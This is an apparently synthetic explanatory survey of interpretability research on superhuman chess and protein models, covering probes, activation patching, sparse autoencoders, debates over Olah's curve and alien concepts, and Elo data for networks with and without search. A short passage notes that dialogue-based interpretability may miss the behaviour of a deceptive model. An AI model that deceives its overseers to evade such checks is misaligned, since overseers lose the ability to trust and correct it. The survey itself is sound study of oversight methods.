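# Interpretability tested on superhuman game and science models

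## Superhuman specialist models and the tools used to look inside them

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its activations, the many thousands of intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. They try to work out what these numbers represent and which of them the answer depends on. Most of this work is on language models doing tasks that the researchers can do themselves. If someone claims that a pattern of activations represents Paris, anyone can judge the claim by reading the sentences that produce the pattern.

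Researchers can check an explanation of a network's behavior against their own understanding of the task, but this check gets much weaker once the network is better at the task than they are. Suppose a chess program chooses a move that strong players would reject, and a researcher explains the choice by an idea about the pawn structure. The explanation may sound right only because it uses familiar words, while the real reason for the move is an idea that no player has had. The researcher's understanding of chess is little help in judging the explanation, because it may not include that idea.

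Specialist models are networks trained for one domain, such as chess or protein sequences. Some are superhuman, meaning better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions. They let researchers study, on a small scale, the problem of understanding a system more capable than its makers, which a general AI system could pose on every subject at once. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explained why the chess program AlphaZero makes a good test. Researchers had already found human-like concepts in other networks, but those networks had learned from human data and did not outperform people, so the concepts may have come from the data or from the networks being fairly simple. AlphaZero learned without any human games, and it plays at a superhuman level when combined with its search procedure.

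### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program with two parts. One is a neural network *f* with parameters θ, which takes a position *s* and returns two things:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*θ(*s*)

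Here **p** is the policy, a probability for each possible move, and *v* is the value, an estimate of the game's outcome from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

The other part is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an ordinary procedure outside the network that explores sequences of moves. Each simulation starts from the current position and favors moves with a high policy probability, good values so far and few visits. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network on that position and adds the resulting value to the averages along the path. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move. The number of visits to each move then gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's original policy probabilities. Much of the program's playing strength comes from this step.

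AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. It picks moves for both sides from π, records the final result *z* (−1, 0 or +1), and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value towards the actual result, the second moves the policy towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the next search, which supplies the next round of targets. In chess, this training took nine hours and 44 million games on several thousand specialised chips. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as distillation, in which search makes the network a stronger player and training teaches the network to reproduce that player's choices. This is a good reason to look inside the network, because a single pass through it has to approximate what hundreds of evaluations would have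 found.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open copy of DeepMind's Go program, and that volunteers then adapted it to chess as Leela Chess Zero (Leela). According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the engine carries out the search and reads the network's weights from a separate file, so a researcher can use the network without the search. According to the same page, Leela switched in 2022 from convolutional networks, which are used for images and were used in AlphaZero, to transformers, which are used in language models.

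A transformer works on a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and in each layer a set of "attention heads" moves information between tokens. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela with 15 layers, 24 heads per layer and 768 numbers per square. The activations after any layer therefore form a table with 64 rows, and a researcher studying what the network has computed about the square h4 can at least start with that square's row. Each head also has a 64 × 64 table of weights that shows how much each square draws on every other.

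*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists Leela's input as 112 grids of 8 × 8, covering the current position, the previous seven, castling rights and a few counters. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy to use only the current position, because their experiments needed slightly altered positions and it is hard to invent a believable history for them. At the output, Leela computes a score for each move from the final numbers on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. It then rules out illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities.

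### Protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Training usually hides some of the amino acids (typically 15%, according to *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction*), and the model predicts them from the visible ones on both sides. Some models, such as ProtGPT2, instead predict the next amino acid from those before it.

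A protein's sequence determines its structure, as *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* points out, so a model can learn a good deal about structure by getting better at filling gaps, even though this task makes no reference to shape or function. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein. Over evolution, a change in one then tends to come with a change in the other, and a model that has learned this coupling can use the visible amino acid to predict the hidden one. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, cite evidence that the models mostly store such patterns of joint evolution rather than the physics of folding.

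The activations describe each amino acid in its context. In the small version of ESM-2 that Simon and Zou studied, each of the six layers has 320 numbers per amino acid. Those numbers can reflect, for example, that the amino acid is in a site where another molecule binds. "Superhuman" has a looser meaning here than in chess, because no person can do the gap-filling task unaided and so there is no human champion to compare the model with. Anyone examining the model has to rely on databases such as Swiss-Prot, in which biologists have annotated the parts of known proteins.

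### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small model trained to read one chosen property from the activations. Take a property that a program can compute from the board, say whether the side to move still has both its bishops. The researcher collects the activations **z** for many thousands of positions and fits weights **w** and an offset *b* so that

σ(**w**ᵀ**z** + *b*)

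comes out near 1 when the bishops are both there and near 0 when they aren't. (σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a graded property such as the mobility of the pieces, the probe leaves σ out.) If the probe does well on fresh positions, a weighted sum is enough to read the property off.

A successful probe only means that a property has become easy to extract, since the bishops are already visible on the board and no layer can add information that the input lacked. McGrath and colleagues therefore train the same probe on the raw input for comparison, and another on random numbers to check that the probe can't fit anything it is given. They also note that probing measures correlation, so a property may be easy to extract and still play no part in the choice of move.

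To find out what a network's output depends on, researchers have to change something. In activation patching, they replace some of the network's activations with those from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method to non-experts using the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

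In a chess example from Jenner and colleagues, White can win by moving a knight to g6. A pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researcher makes a second position that differs by a single piece, so that the knight move no longer works. The researcher then runs the network on the original position, but in one layer replaces the row for h4 with the row from the altered position. A large drop in the probability of the knight move would mean that the original row held information the network's output depended on.

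The direction of the swap affects which components a researcher finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish putting altered activations into the original run, which tests whether the originals were necessary, from putting original activations into the altered run, which tests whether they are sufficient. If either of two components can do the job alone, altering one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both. Restoring either one to an altered run brings the behaviour back, so the test for sufficiency finds them. If the job needs both components together, the test for necessity finds them and the test for sufficiency misses them. Patching also misses whatever the two inputs have in common.

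Ablation is a cruder method than patching. The researcher overwrites activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, and sees what stops working. In Leela, one can set to zero only the attention weight through which square g6 uses information from h4. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average to zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they prefer patching to either. Ablation removes everything an activation carries and tends to push the network further from its normal states, so damage is harder to interpret.

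Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to change what the network does. In a protein model, a researcher might take the direction associated with a repeating pattern, strengthen it at a few amino acids, and see whether the predictions for neighbouring amino acids start to follow the pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for, which is a serious handicap if the network contains concepts that people lack. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It starts from the observation that single neurons are often hard to label, because, on the account that Simon and Zou follow, one neuron takes part in representing several unrelated things. So the SAE looks for directions that combine many neurons, and rewrites an activation vector **x** as

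**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Each **d**ᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than **x** has numbers. The strength *f*ᵢ(**x**) is zero or positive, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input, which is what "sparse" means. The vector **b** is a fixed offset, called the bias. A feature is a direction together with its strength on each input. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard training recipe, which minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths, where λ controls how heavily feature use is penalised.

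Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let the activation be **x** = (1.3, 1.7, 0.65), the bias **b** = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the dictionary four directions:

| Feature | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 |

The sum is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.3, 1.7, 0.6), which differs from **x** by 0.05 in the last coordinate. Strengths of 1.2, 1.6, 0.5 and 0 would give the same sum without feature 4. But they add up to 3.3 instead of 2.5, so with λ = 0.1 the loss would be 0.05 + 0.33 = 0.38 instead of 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes toward the description with two features.

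The arithmetic doesn't show what feature 4 represents. To name it, a researcher gathers the positions where it is strongest and looks for what they share. They might all have a knight on f3, to use an example from Karvonen and colleagues, and a program could then check that label on thousands of other positions. If the positions share something that no player has a word for, it may be impossible to write such a program. Proteins pose a milder version of the same problem. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* acknowledges that working out the biophysical meaning of features still takes experts a lot of manual analysis.

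A researcher who plays chess badly can still locate a representation in a chess model, which means finding it and showing that it affects the output. Interpreting the representation means explaining in human terms what it stands for, and the researcher's own ignorance makes this harder. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists bias in human labelling among the main limitations of SAEs. It also lists feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower features, and the lack of any guarantee that the dictionary found is the only one that fits.

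### Why games attract this work

Some of these checks are easy to do in games. A program can use the rules to list every legal move in any position, so researchers can generate hundreds of altered positions and automatically discard the illegal ones. Many candidate features are also easy to define exactly. For example, twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 true-or-false statements such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess theory also exists as code. The engine Stockfish 8 has functions that score king safety, mobility, passed pawns and other concepts, and McGrath and colleagues could use these directly as targets for their probes.

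Engines also give a nearly correct evaluation of a position, so an examiner who can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a blunder can check it with a program that plays far better than any person. With six or seven pieces left on the board, the examiner doesn't need an engine. Endgame tablebases, computed by working backwards through all possible positions, list the best move, as Silver and colleagues note. These tools can show whether the move was good, but not whether the network chose it for the reason the researcher gives.

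Chess strength is measured on a common scale, the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they correspond to expected scores, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. In the table published by FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player expects 0.50 per game against an equal opponent, 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower, and 0.92 against one rated 400 points lower. Monroe and colleagues put the usual range at about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest people, but note that exact numbers depend on the group of players and the rating system. A rating of 2600 from an online site can therefore represent a different level of skill from a 2600 earned in FIDE tournaments. Silver and colleagues also remark that strong chess programs draw so many of their games that differences between them look smaller on the Elo scale than they would in Go or shogi.

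## Three expectations about interpretability beyond human ability

Researchers disagree about how well their tools will work on a network that may base its choices on ideas no person has had. Some expect interpretability to keep working on models that surpass people, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Others expect it to work less well as the models' concepts move away from human ones. Still others think that studying networks for chess or proteins can't settle the disagreement, because these networks differ too much from general AI systems or aren't superhuman in the part that researchers inspect.

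### Olah's curve

The best-known case for optimism is in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), an account of Olah's opinions by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) Olah led a team at the AI company OpenAI that studied how image classifiers work internally. Hubinger presented the post as an interpretation, and Olah commented that it was pretty accurate.

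Olah believes that networks learn meaningful features, and that people could understand all of them with enough work, down to inspecting every neuron. Hubinger compares this to running a compiler in reverse, turning a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. In the comments, Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, suggested a working definition of "faithful", which is that the readable version could replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

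Whether this stays feasible depends on how much harder the work gets as models improve. Olah pictures a curve of interpretability against model strength. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, start high because anyone can read their coefficients. The curve then falls because, Olah theorizes, a somewhat stronger model lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs and relies on confused substitutes. With more capacity it can form the proper concepts, and the curve rises again until roughly human level. As an example, Olah compares two image classifiers, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. InceptionV1 is both stronger and easier to interpret. In this picture, the curve falls again past human level because the concepts stay crisp but become alien.

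This is thin evidence for a curve that people now apply to many kinds of models. In the discussion under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah wrote that the graph dates from a talk in about 2017 and was only a vague intuition. Olah listed some informal observations in its favour: a handwritten-digit model with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard, while AlexNet and then InceptionV1 are noticeably easier. Olah also gave other possible explanations: the harder models may have overfitted their training data, they may pack more concepts into overlapping sets of neurons, or vision models may be peculiar. In the same post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that the dip exists for language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

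Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested the rising part of the curve more carefully. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images and four foundation models, which developers pretrain for general use. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, with the active regions marked, and then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the larger of the two labelled-image models scored 86, and the four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. A second task, in which people described the features in words, gave much the same ranking.

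So the newer, more accurate models were harder to interpret, the opposite of what the rising part of the curve predicts, unless these models are already past the peak. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. They didn't test this, and they found a simpler explanation. Models whose features covered small, definite regions of an image were much easier to interpret (rank correlation 0.91), and the foundation models' features tended to be diffuse.

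They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability because none of its correlations with task performance was significant, but six models are too few to support that. The correlations were close to zero for grouping parts into objects, but ranged from −0.48 to −0.77 for classifying images and dividing them into regions. If the negative correlations held up in a larger sample, they would show a substantial decline in interpretability as performance on those tasks improves.

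The optimists have better evidence from language models designed to be readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that all four measures of interpretability improved with scale in two families of such models, trained over a thousandfold range of computing power. But AlphaZero and ESM-2 were not designed to be readable, so the optimists need another reason to expect readable concepts in them.

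One possible reason is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different learners to summarise it in the same ways. Such a summary, or abstraction, discards most details of a system and keeps the information needed to predict the parts of interest. But according to *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the match between an AI's abstractions and ours probably depends heavily on how similar its data and knowledge are to ours. AlphaZero is a fairly strict test because it learned the same game humans play without seeing any human games.

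### Learning from the model

If Olah is right, people could use interpretability to learn about the world as well as to check a model for faults. Olah calls this "microscope AI", a term from a colleague, Nick Cammarata. Researchers would train a model to predict some data, read out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with the knowledge. Olah gives the example of Google Translate. People ordinarily use it to translate text, but microscope AI would let them extract the knowledge of languages inside it.

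A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would sit on the curve. Olah called any answer wild speculation, but guessed that the program had abstractions human players lack and hoped people could understand them with effort. On this reading, the curve falls gradually at the end, because the concepts take more and more work to master but remain very useful to anyone who does.

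In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, pointed out that people had already had a few years to confirm this in Go. Players had changed their openings after watching the programs, and used the programs' estimates to review their own games. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the networks. (DeepMind researchers have since tried to teach chess grandmasters this way.) Filan also argued that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to extract. Neuroscientists struggle to recover even ordinary human concepts from the wiring of the brain.

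Hubinger thinks the final fall of the curve may not happen, because it depends on the overseer being an unaided human. With an "amplified" overseer, meaning a person helped by AI systems, interpretability might keep rising or level off. Hubinger calls this plausible but gives no mechanism.

A recent method shows what such help might look like. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), including Hubinger, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the words alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. Editing the descriptions could also change the model's behaviour. When one description suggested that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote it to be about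 a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time.

The missing 20 to 40% is the main worry for someone overseeing a superhuman model. It may be noise, a weakness of the second copy, or information that can't be expressed well in words, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. The describing model's output also contains false details. Its description of a text about a royal dynasty may include a king who isn't in the text. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but an invented chess idea would be much harder to detect.

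*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model do the teaching, an approach it calls agentic interpretability. A language model holds a long conversation with a person, keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and offers tailored explanations without being asked. In the paper's hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", through puzzles slightly beyond what the player can do alone.

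They also explain how to check that the player has learned something, even if the model can't talk. Suppose a function *f* gives the value of the model's concept for any position *x*. The player guesses the value for positions that weren't in the lessons, and the researcher compares each guess with *f*(*x*). A player who does well has learned something about the concept, even if nobody can define it. If researchers can't compute *f*, Kim and colleagues would look at results, such as whether the player's Elo rating improves. That is weaker evidence, because ratings also rise with ordinary practice.

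The dialogue needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that it may miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive, and that methods that examine the network's internals may be better suited to high-stakes uses. Even an honest model may be a poor teacher, since models have little insight into why they do well or badly. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to state the rules of their grammar.

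### Concepts that people lack

Pessimists expect interpretability to fall once models surpass human ability, as in the last part of Olah's curve. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons for this. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the human way may mostly reflect human needs. Unfamiliar concepts may also be more useful for hard tasks. And if the world is very unlike our picture of it, a model that learns it better will move further from that picture.

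The essay doesn't apply this expectation to every kind of concept. Once a model recognises dogs by the features that people use, there may be no better way, so its concept of a dog should stay the same. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to change, as people's concepts in those fields have. Models may also invent specialised concepts for particular purposes, as people invented the pawn for chess. If this is correct, image classifiers, the source of Olah's curve, are among the least likely places to find alien concepts, and games and molecular biology are better places to look.

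*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues more bluntly that the expert systems of forty years ago could already do whatever human-readable rules can capture, and that this wasn't enough. It concludes that the valuable part of a language model must be the part that such rules can't capture. Chess fits this argument poorly, because Stockfish 8 evaluates positions using rules that people wrote and, with search, plays better than any person. People also understand many things that they can't reduce to rules. A good chess player, for example, can tell that a king is unsafe without a complete definition of safety.

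Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) develop the pessimistic view in most detail in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They use *M* for the distinctions a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to a concept of their own. They call the remainder, *X* = *M* \ *H*, "xeno-representations". Their paper is about language models, but they think the problem applies to learned representations in general.

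Their main point is that researchers might locate a representation but be unable to interpret it. They use "designation" to mean picking out a representation without saying what it means. A good candidate for a xeno-representation would appear reliably across many contexts, and intervening on it would have specific effects. Human labels for it would be poor or unstable even though the structure was stable.

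Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. One is a "syntactic braid", which tracks a joint relation between clause depth, token position, punctuation and sequence length that matches no grammatical category. It would also be hard to show that any real candidate belonged in *X*, since someone might find a good description of it later. The paper allows for this.

Their argument about search is stronger. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in networks, but this may reflect the tools as much as the networks. Probes need labels that people supply, and researchers usually judge even SAE features by whether somebody can name them. The chess probes of McGrath and colleagues, for example, could only find concepts that somebody had already written down.

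### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues add a mathematical argument about how many distinctions are possible. Let *Z* be the set of all internal states a network could have at some layer. A property is any subset of *Z*, consisting of the states that have it. For example, "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold *t*" picks out one subset. (The refusal direction is a direction in a language model's activations that researchers have linked to declining requests.) The set of all properties is the power set 𝒫(*Z*).

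A description, whether in English, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. One can arrange all such strings in a numbered list, so there are only countably many. Each describes at most one property, so the set *D* of describable properties is countable too. But if *Z* is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that 𝒫(*Z*) is uncountable. Therefore

𝒫(*Z*) \ *D* ≠ ∅

and some properties have no finite description.

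Real networks compute with finite precision, so *Z* is finite and one could in principle describe any property by listing its states. But most properties have no short description. For example, 20 states give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 properties, but only 1,023 binary strings have fewer than ten digits, so descriptions that short cover less than one property in a thousand.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that a trained network uses any of the indescribable properties. If temperature can take infinitely many values, nearly all sets of temperatures are also indescribable, but a thermostat uses only the set "below 20 degrees". Pierucci and colleagues concede that most subsets of *Z* are arbitrary cuts through activation space, and that it is an empirical question whether trained networks use any that people can't interpret.

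The objection can be taken further, because a network is a finite object, made up of a list of weights and a program that runs them. If a later part of the network responds to some property, the weights and program together describe that property as the set of states that trigger the response. So any property that the network uses in this way belongs to *D*, and the network uses none of the indescribable ones this way.

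This gives optimists little support, because a description can be too long to follow, or short but uninformative. "Neuron 1383 fires", an example from Kim and colleagues, completely describes a property in three words but gives no idea what the property is about. The important question is whether the distinctions a network uses have reasonably short descriptions in terms that people know or could learn, and counting can't answer it.

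### Whether specialist models can decide the matter

Someone could agree that the question is empirical but doubt that chess networks will answer it. When Olah reports progress on vision models, people usually reply that models with some other property, such as planning, language or greater size, are different. The same objection can be made about specialist models, which learn one narrow domain and are often small. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the most capable Leela Zero network has 47 million parameters, about a third as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. Olah finds the worry reasonable, but recalls that in 2013 many people thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and sees a risk that people will change the standard for success whenever someone meets it.

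The other doubt is whether the networks being studied are superhuman on their own. Much of AlphaZero's playing strength comes from its tree search, while probes and patches examine only the network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* uses the word "superhuman" in its title but studies Leela Zero's network without the search. It cites an estimate that KataGo, a stronger Go program, played at about the level of a top-100 European player in 2022 when it used only its policy. KataGo needed a small amount of search to beat everyone.

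This objection is serious, but the experiments still have some value. The policy network learns to predict the results of search, so it may contain ideas that no player has had, even if it plays worse than the best people. Conversely, a program that beats everyone may contain many parts that a beginner could follow. Researchers therefore have to examine what each representation contributes, as well as how strong the whole network is.

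Tests on specialist models also seem more useful for challenging optimism about interpretability than for supporting it. If the tools failed on a small network that plays a game with fixed rules, where excellent engines can check the results, it would be surprising if they worked on a much larger general model. Success on the small network would be weaker evidence about the larger one. But failure might not carry over either, because language models learn from human writing and may keep more human concepts than AlphaZero did.

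### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement that experiments can address is whether the inspected part of a program is superhuman. Being able to interpret a network that plays like a strong amateur is no evidence about whether we can interpret networks that play better than any human.

The views differ on whether human concepts still fit a sufficiently strong network. On Olah's curve, familiar concepts should become easier to find as a model approaches human level, then harder to find beyond it. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether people can learn what those concepts fail to explain. Kim and colleagues' test applies directly to this question because it checks whether players who have studied an unfamiliar concept recognise it in new positions.

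Explaining a network's decision takes more than listing its concepts. Olah's reverse compilation also requires tracing the steps by which the network turns those concepts into a move, and someone who can trace them should be able to find the network's mistakes. Olah's team at OpenAI measured progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher alters a network and another has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Game networks also have faults that nobody planted. A Go expert commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* notes positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group of stones is one move from capture. If researchers can trace such failures to their source, they still have to show that the same methods would work on a general AI system, where they may have no engine to identify wrong answers.

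## Which of the inspected networks are really superhuman

The chess networks that researchers have inspected vary widely in how well they play without search. The biology models don't use search, but superhuman performance is harder to define for them.

### Chess programs with and without search

The full chess programs are clearly superhuman. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, itself a superhuman program. Leela has since beaten newer versions of Stockfish. According to Monroe and colleagues, Leela with their Chessformer network beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout event and won two other tournaments with about 40 entrants each.

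*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much strength remains without the search. It calculated Elo ratings from 400 games between each pair of programs.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

"Policy only" means playing the most probable move after one pass through the network. "Value only" means running the network on the position after every legal move and choosing the move with the best result. That takes about 30 passes, so it is a search one move deep. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that value only rates about 150 points higher than policy only in puzzle tests. The policy-only rating is therefore the better guide for an experiment on how a single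 pass chooses a move.

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. By the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its policy alone, and Leela about 96%.

The networks are still relevant to superhuman chess. Everything AlphaZero learned is in its network, so a complete explanation of the network would cover all the learned parts of a superhuman player. But a particular move may depend on the hundreds of positions that the search compared, and a study of a single forward pass can't recover that comparison. A probe that finds king safety in AlphaZero's network shows that a superhuman program contains a readable concept, but the program's best moves may still depend on something else. Researchers who use the search's choices to pick out concepts have a stronger claim, because those choices come from the superhuman player.

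### A searchless network against people

The ratings in the table don't measure how the networks would do against people. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one of their own networks the 2299 rating it had earned against other programs on the chess website Lichess. They trained this 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's score for every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without a tree search.

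In fast games against people on Lichess, the same network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. They offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network chances to spoil a win. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely.

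The network sometimes made aimless moves in winning positions instead of finishing the game. To address this, the bot played Stockfish's choice when the network's five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The 2895 rating may therefore slightly overstate the network's strength, and it is still below the rating of about 3000 that Monroe and colleagues give for the strongest human players.

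If the same gap applied to the other networks, Leela's policy would be rated about 2890 against people on Lichess and AlphaZero's about 2370. This is a rough guess, since part of the gap probably comes from faults specific to this one network. Still, it suggests that Leela's policy is near grandmaster level in fast games and that AlphaZero's is well below it.

Strength also depends on the kind of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed the 270-million-parameter network for human concepts. The paper gives the network's rating as 2750, which matches neither figure from Ruoss and colleagues, and reports that its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces are shuffled. The Chess960 results therefore concern a much weaker player, and any conclusion about concepts in a "grandmaster"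 network applies only to ordinary chess. Even a full program's rating is an average over the opponents it meets, and attackers have beaten strong Go programs with unusual strategies.

### Leela's rating after each layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues rated the play of a Leela network at every stage of a single pass. Jenner and colleagues used a modified copy of this network for their look-ahead experiments. To get a move from an early layer, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which removes the contributions of all later layers and feeds the rest to the policy head, the part that turns the final activations into move probabilities.

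Each stage then played every other stage from 200 standard openings, with both colors. In the main tournament, each stage always played its most probable move. In another, it drew moves at random according to its own probabilities (a "temperature" of 1), so it sometimes played moves it rated poorly. Sandmann and colleagues also ran each stage as a bot on Lichess at three speeds. Each bot drew its first five moves at random and then played its top choice.

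| After layer | Tournament, top move | Tournament, random draw | Lichess bullet | Lichess blitz | Lichess rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | 46 | 817 | 545 | 492 |
| 0 | 609 | 387 | 843 | 631 | 617 |
| 1 | 655 | 391 | 907 | 611 | 569 |
| 2 | 730 | 469 | 930 | 655 | 669 |
| 3 | 832 | 585 | 961 | 740 | 789 |
| 4 | 908 | 718 | 998 | 723 | 791 |
| 5 | 993 | 810 | 1071 | 815 | 871 |
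| 6 | 997 | 799 | 1085 | 815 | 907 |
| 7 | 1028 | 816 | 1087 | 827 | 954 |
| 8 | 1030 | 813 | 1096 | 906 | 954 |
| 9 | 1055 | 851 | 1094 | 952 | 985 |
| 10 | 1082 | 872 | 1124 | 860 | 1008 |
| 11 | 1117 | 876 | 1159 | 946 | 1072 |
| 12 | 1356 | 1065 | 1399 | 1205 | 1324 |
| 13 | 1670 | 1119 | 1622 | 1482 | 1637 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 | 1367 | 2306 | 2099 | 2237 |

The rating scale again derives from the 270-million-parameter network. Sandmann and colleagues entered the Leela policy that Ruoss and colleagues had tested, with its rating fixed at 2292. Their own full network was rated 2268, a difference within the margin of error. The two may be the same network, since both papers use a Leela network called T82 with 15 blocks and a width of 768, though Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional and Sandmann and colleagues as a transformer.

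In the random-draw column, the 2292 player kept choosing its top move and won nearly every game, so only the differences within the column are informative. The Lichess ratings come from games against other bots, and many of those games are repetitive. The network does the same computation at any time control, so the 207-point gap between its bullet and blitz ratings probably reflects the opponents and the separate rating pools.

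In the main tournament, the rating rises by only 124 points from layer 5 to layer 11, and then the last layer alone adds 598. A concept found in layer 6 therefore comes from a stage at which the network can't yet produce good moves. Earlier layers may still contain useful information about chess in a form that the policy head can't use, because the head was trained on the final layer's output.

Search repairs many of the network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't. The engine found the right move in 53.7% of these puzzles when limited to searching eight positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048. Experiments on look-ahead or on whole decisions can thus reveal how a network of perhaps grandmaster strength chooses its moves, but they can't explain the moves that only the full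 engine finds.

### Newer chess networks

Monroe and colleagues rated their own 191-million-parameter Leela network at 2374 when it played by policy and 2466 when it played by value. The 270-million-parameter network is rated 2299 on the same scale. All three ratings are well below the 2858 that Ruoss and colleagues measured for an older Leela with search.

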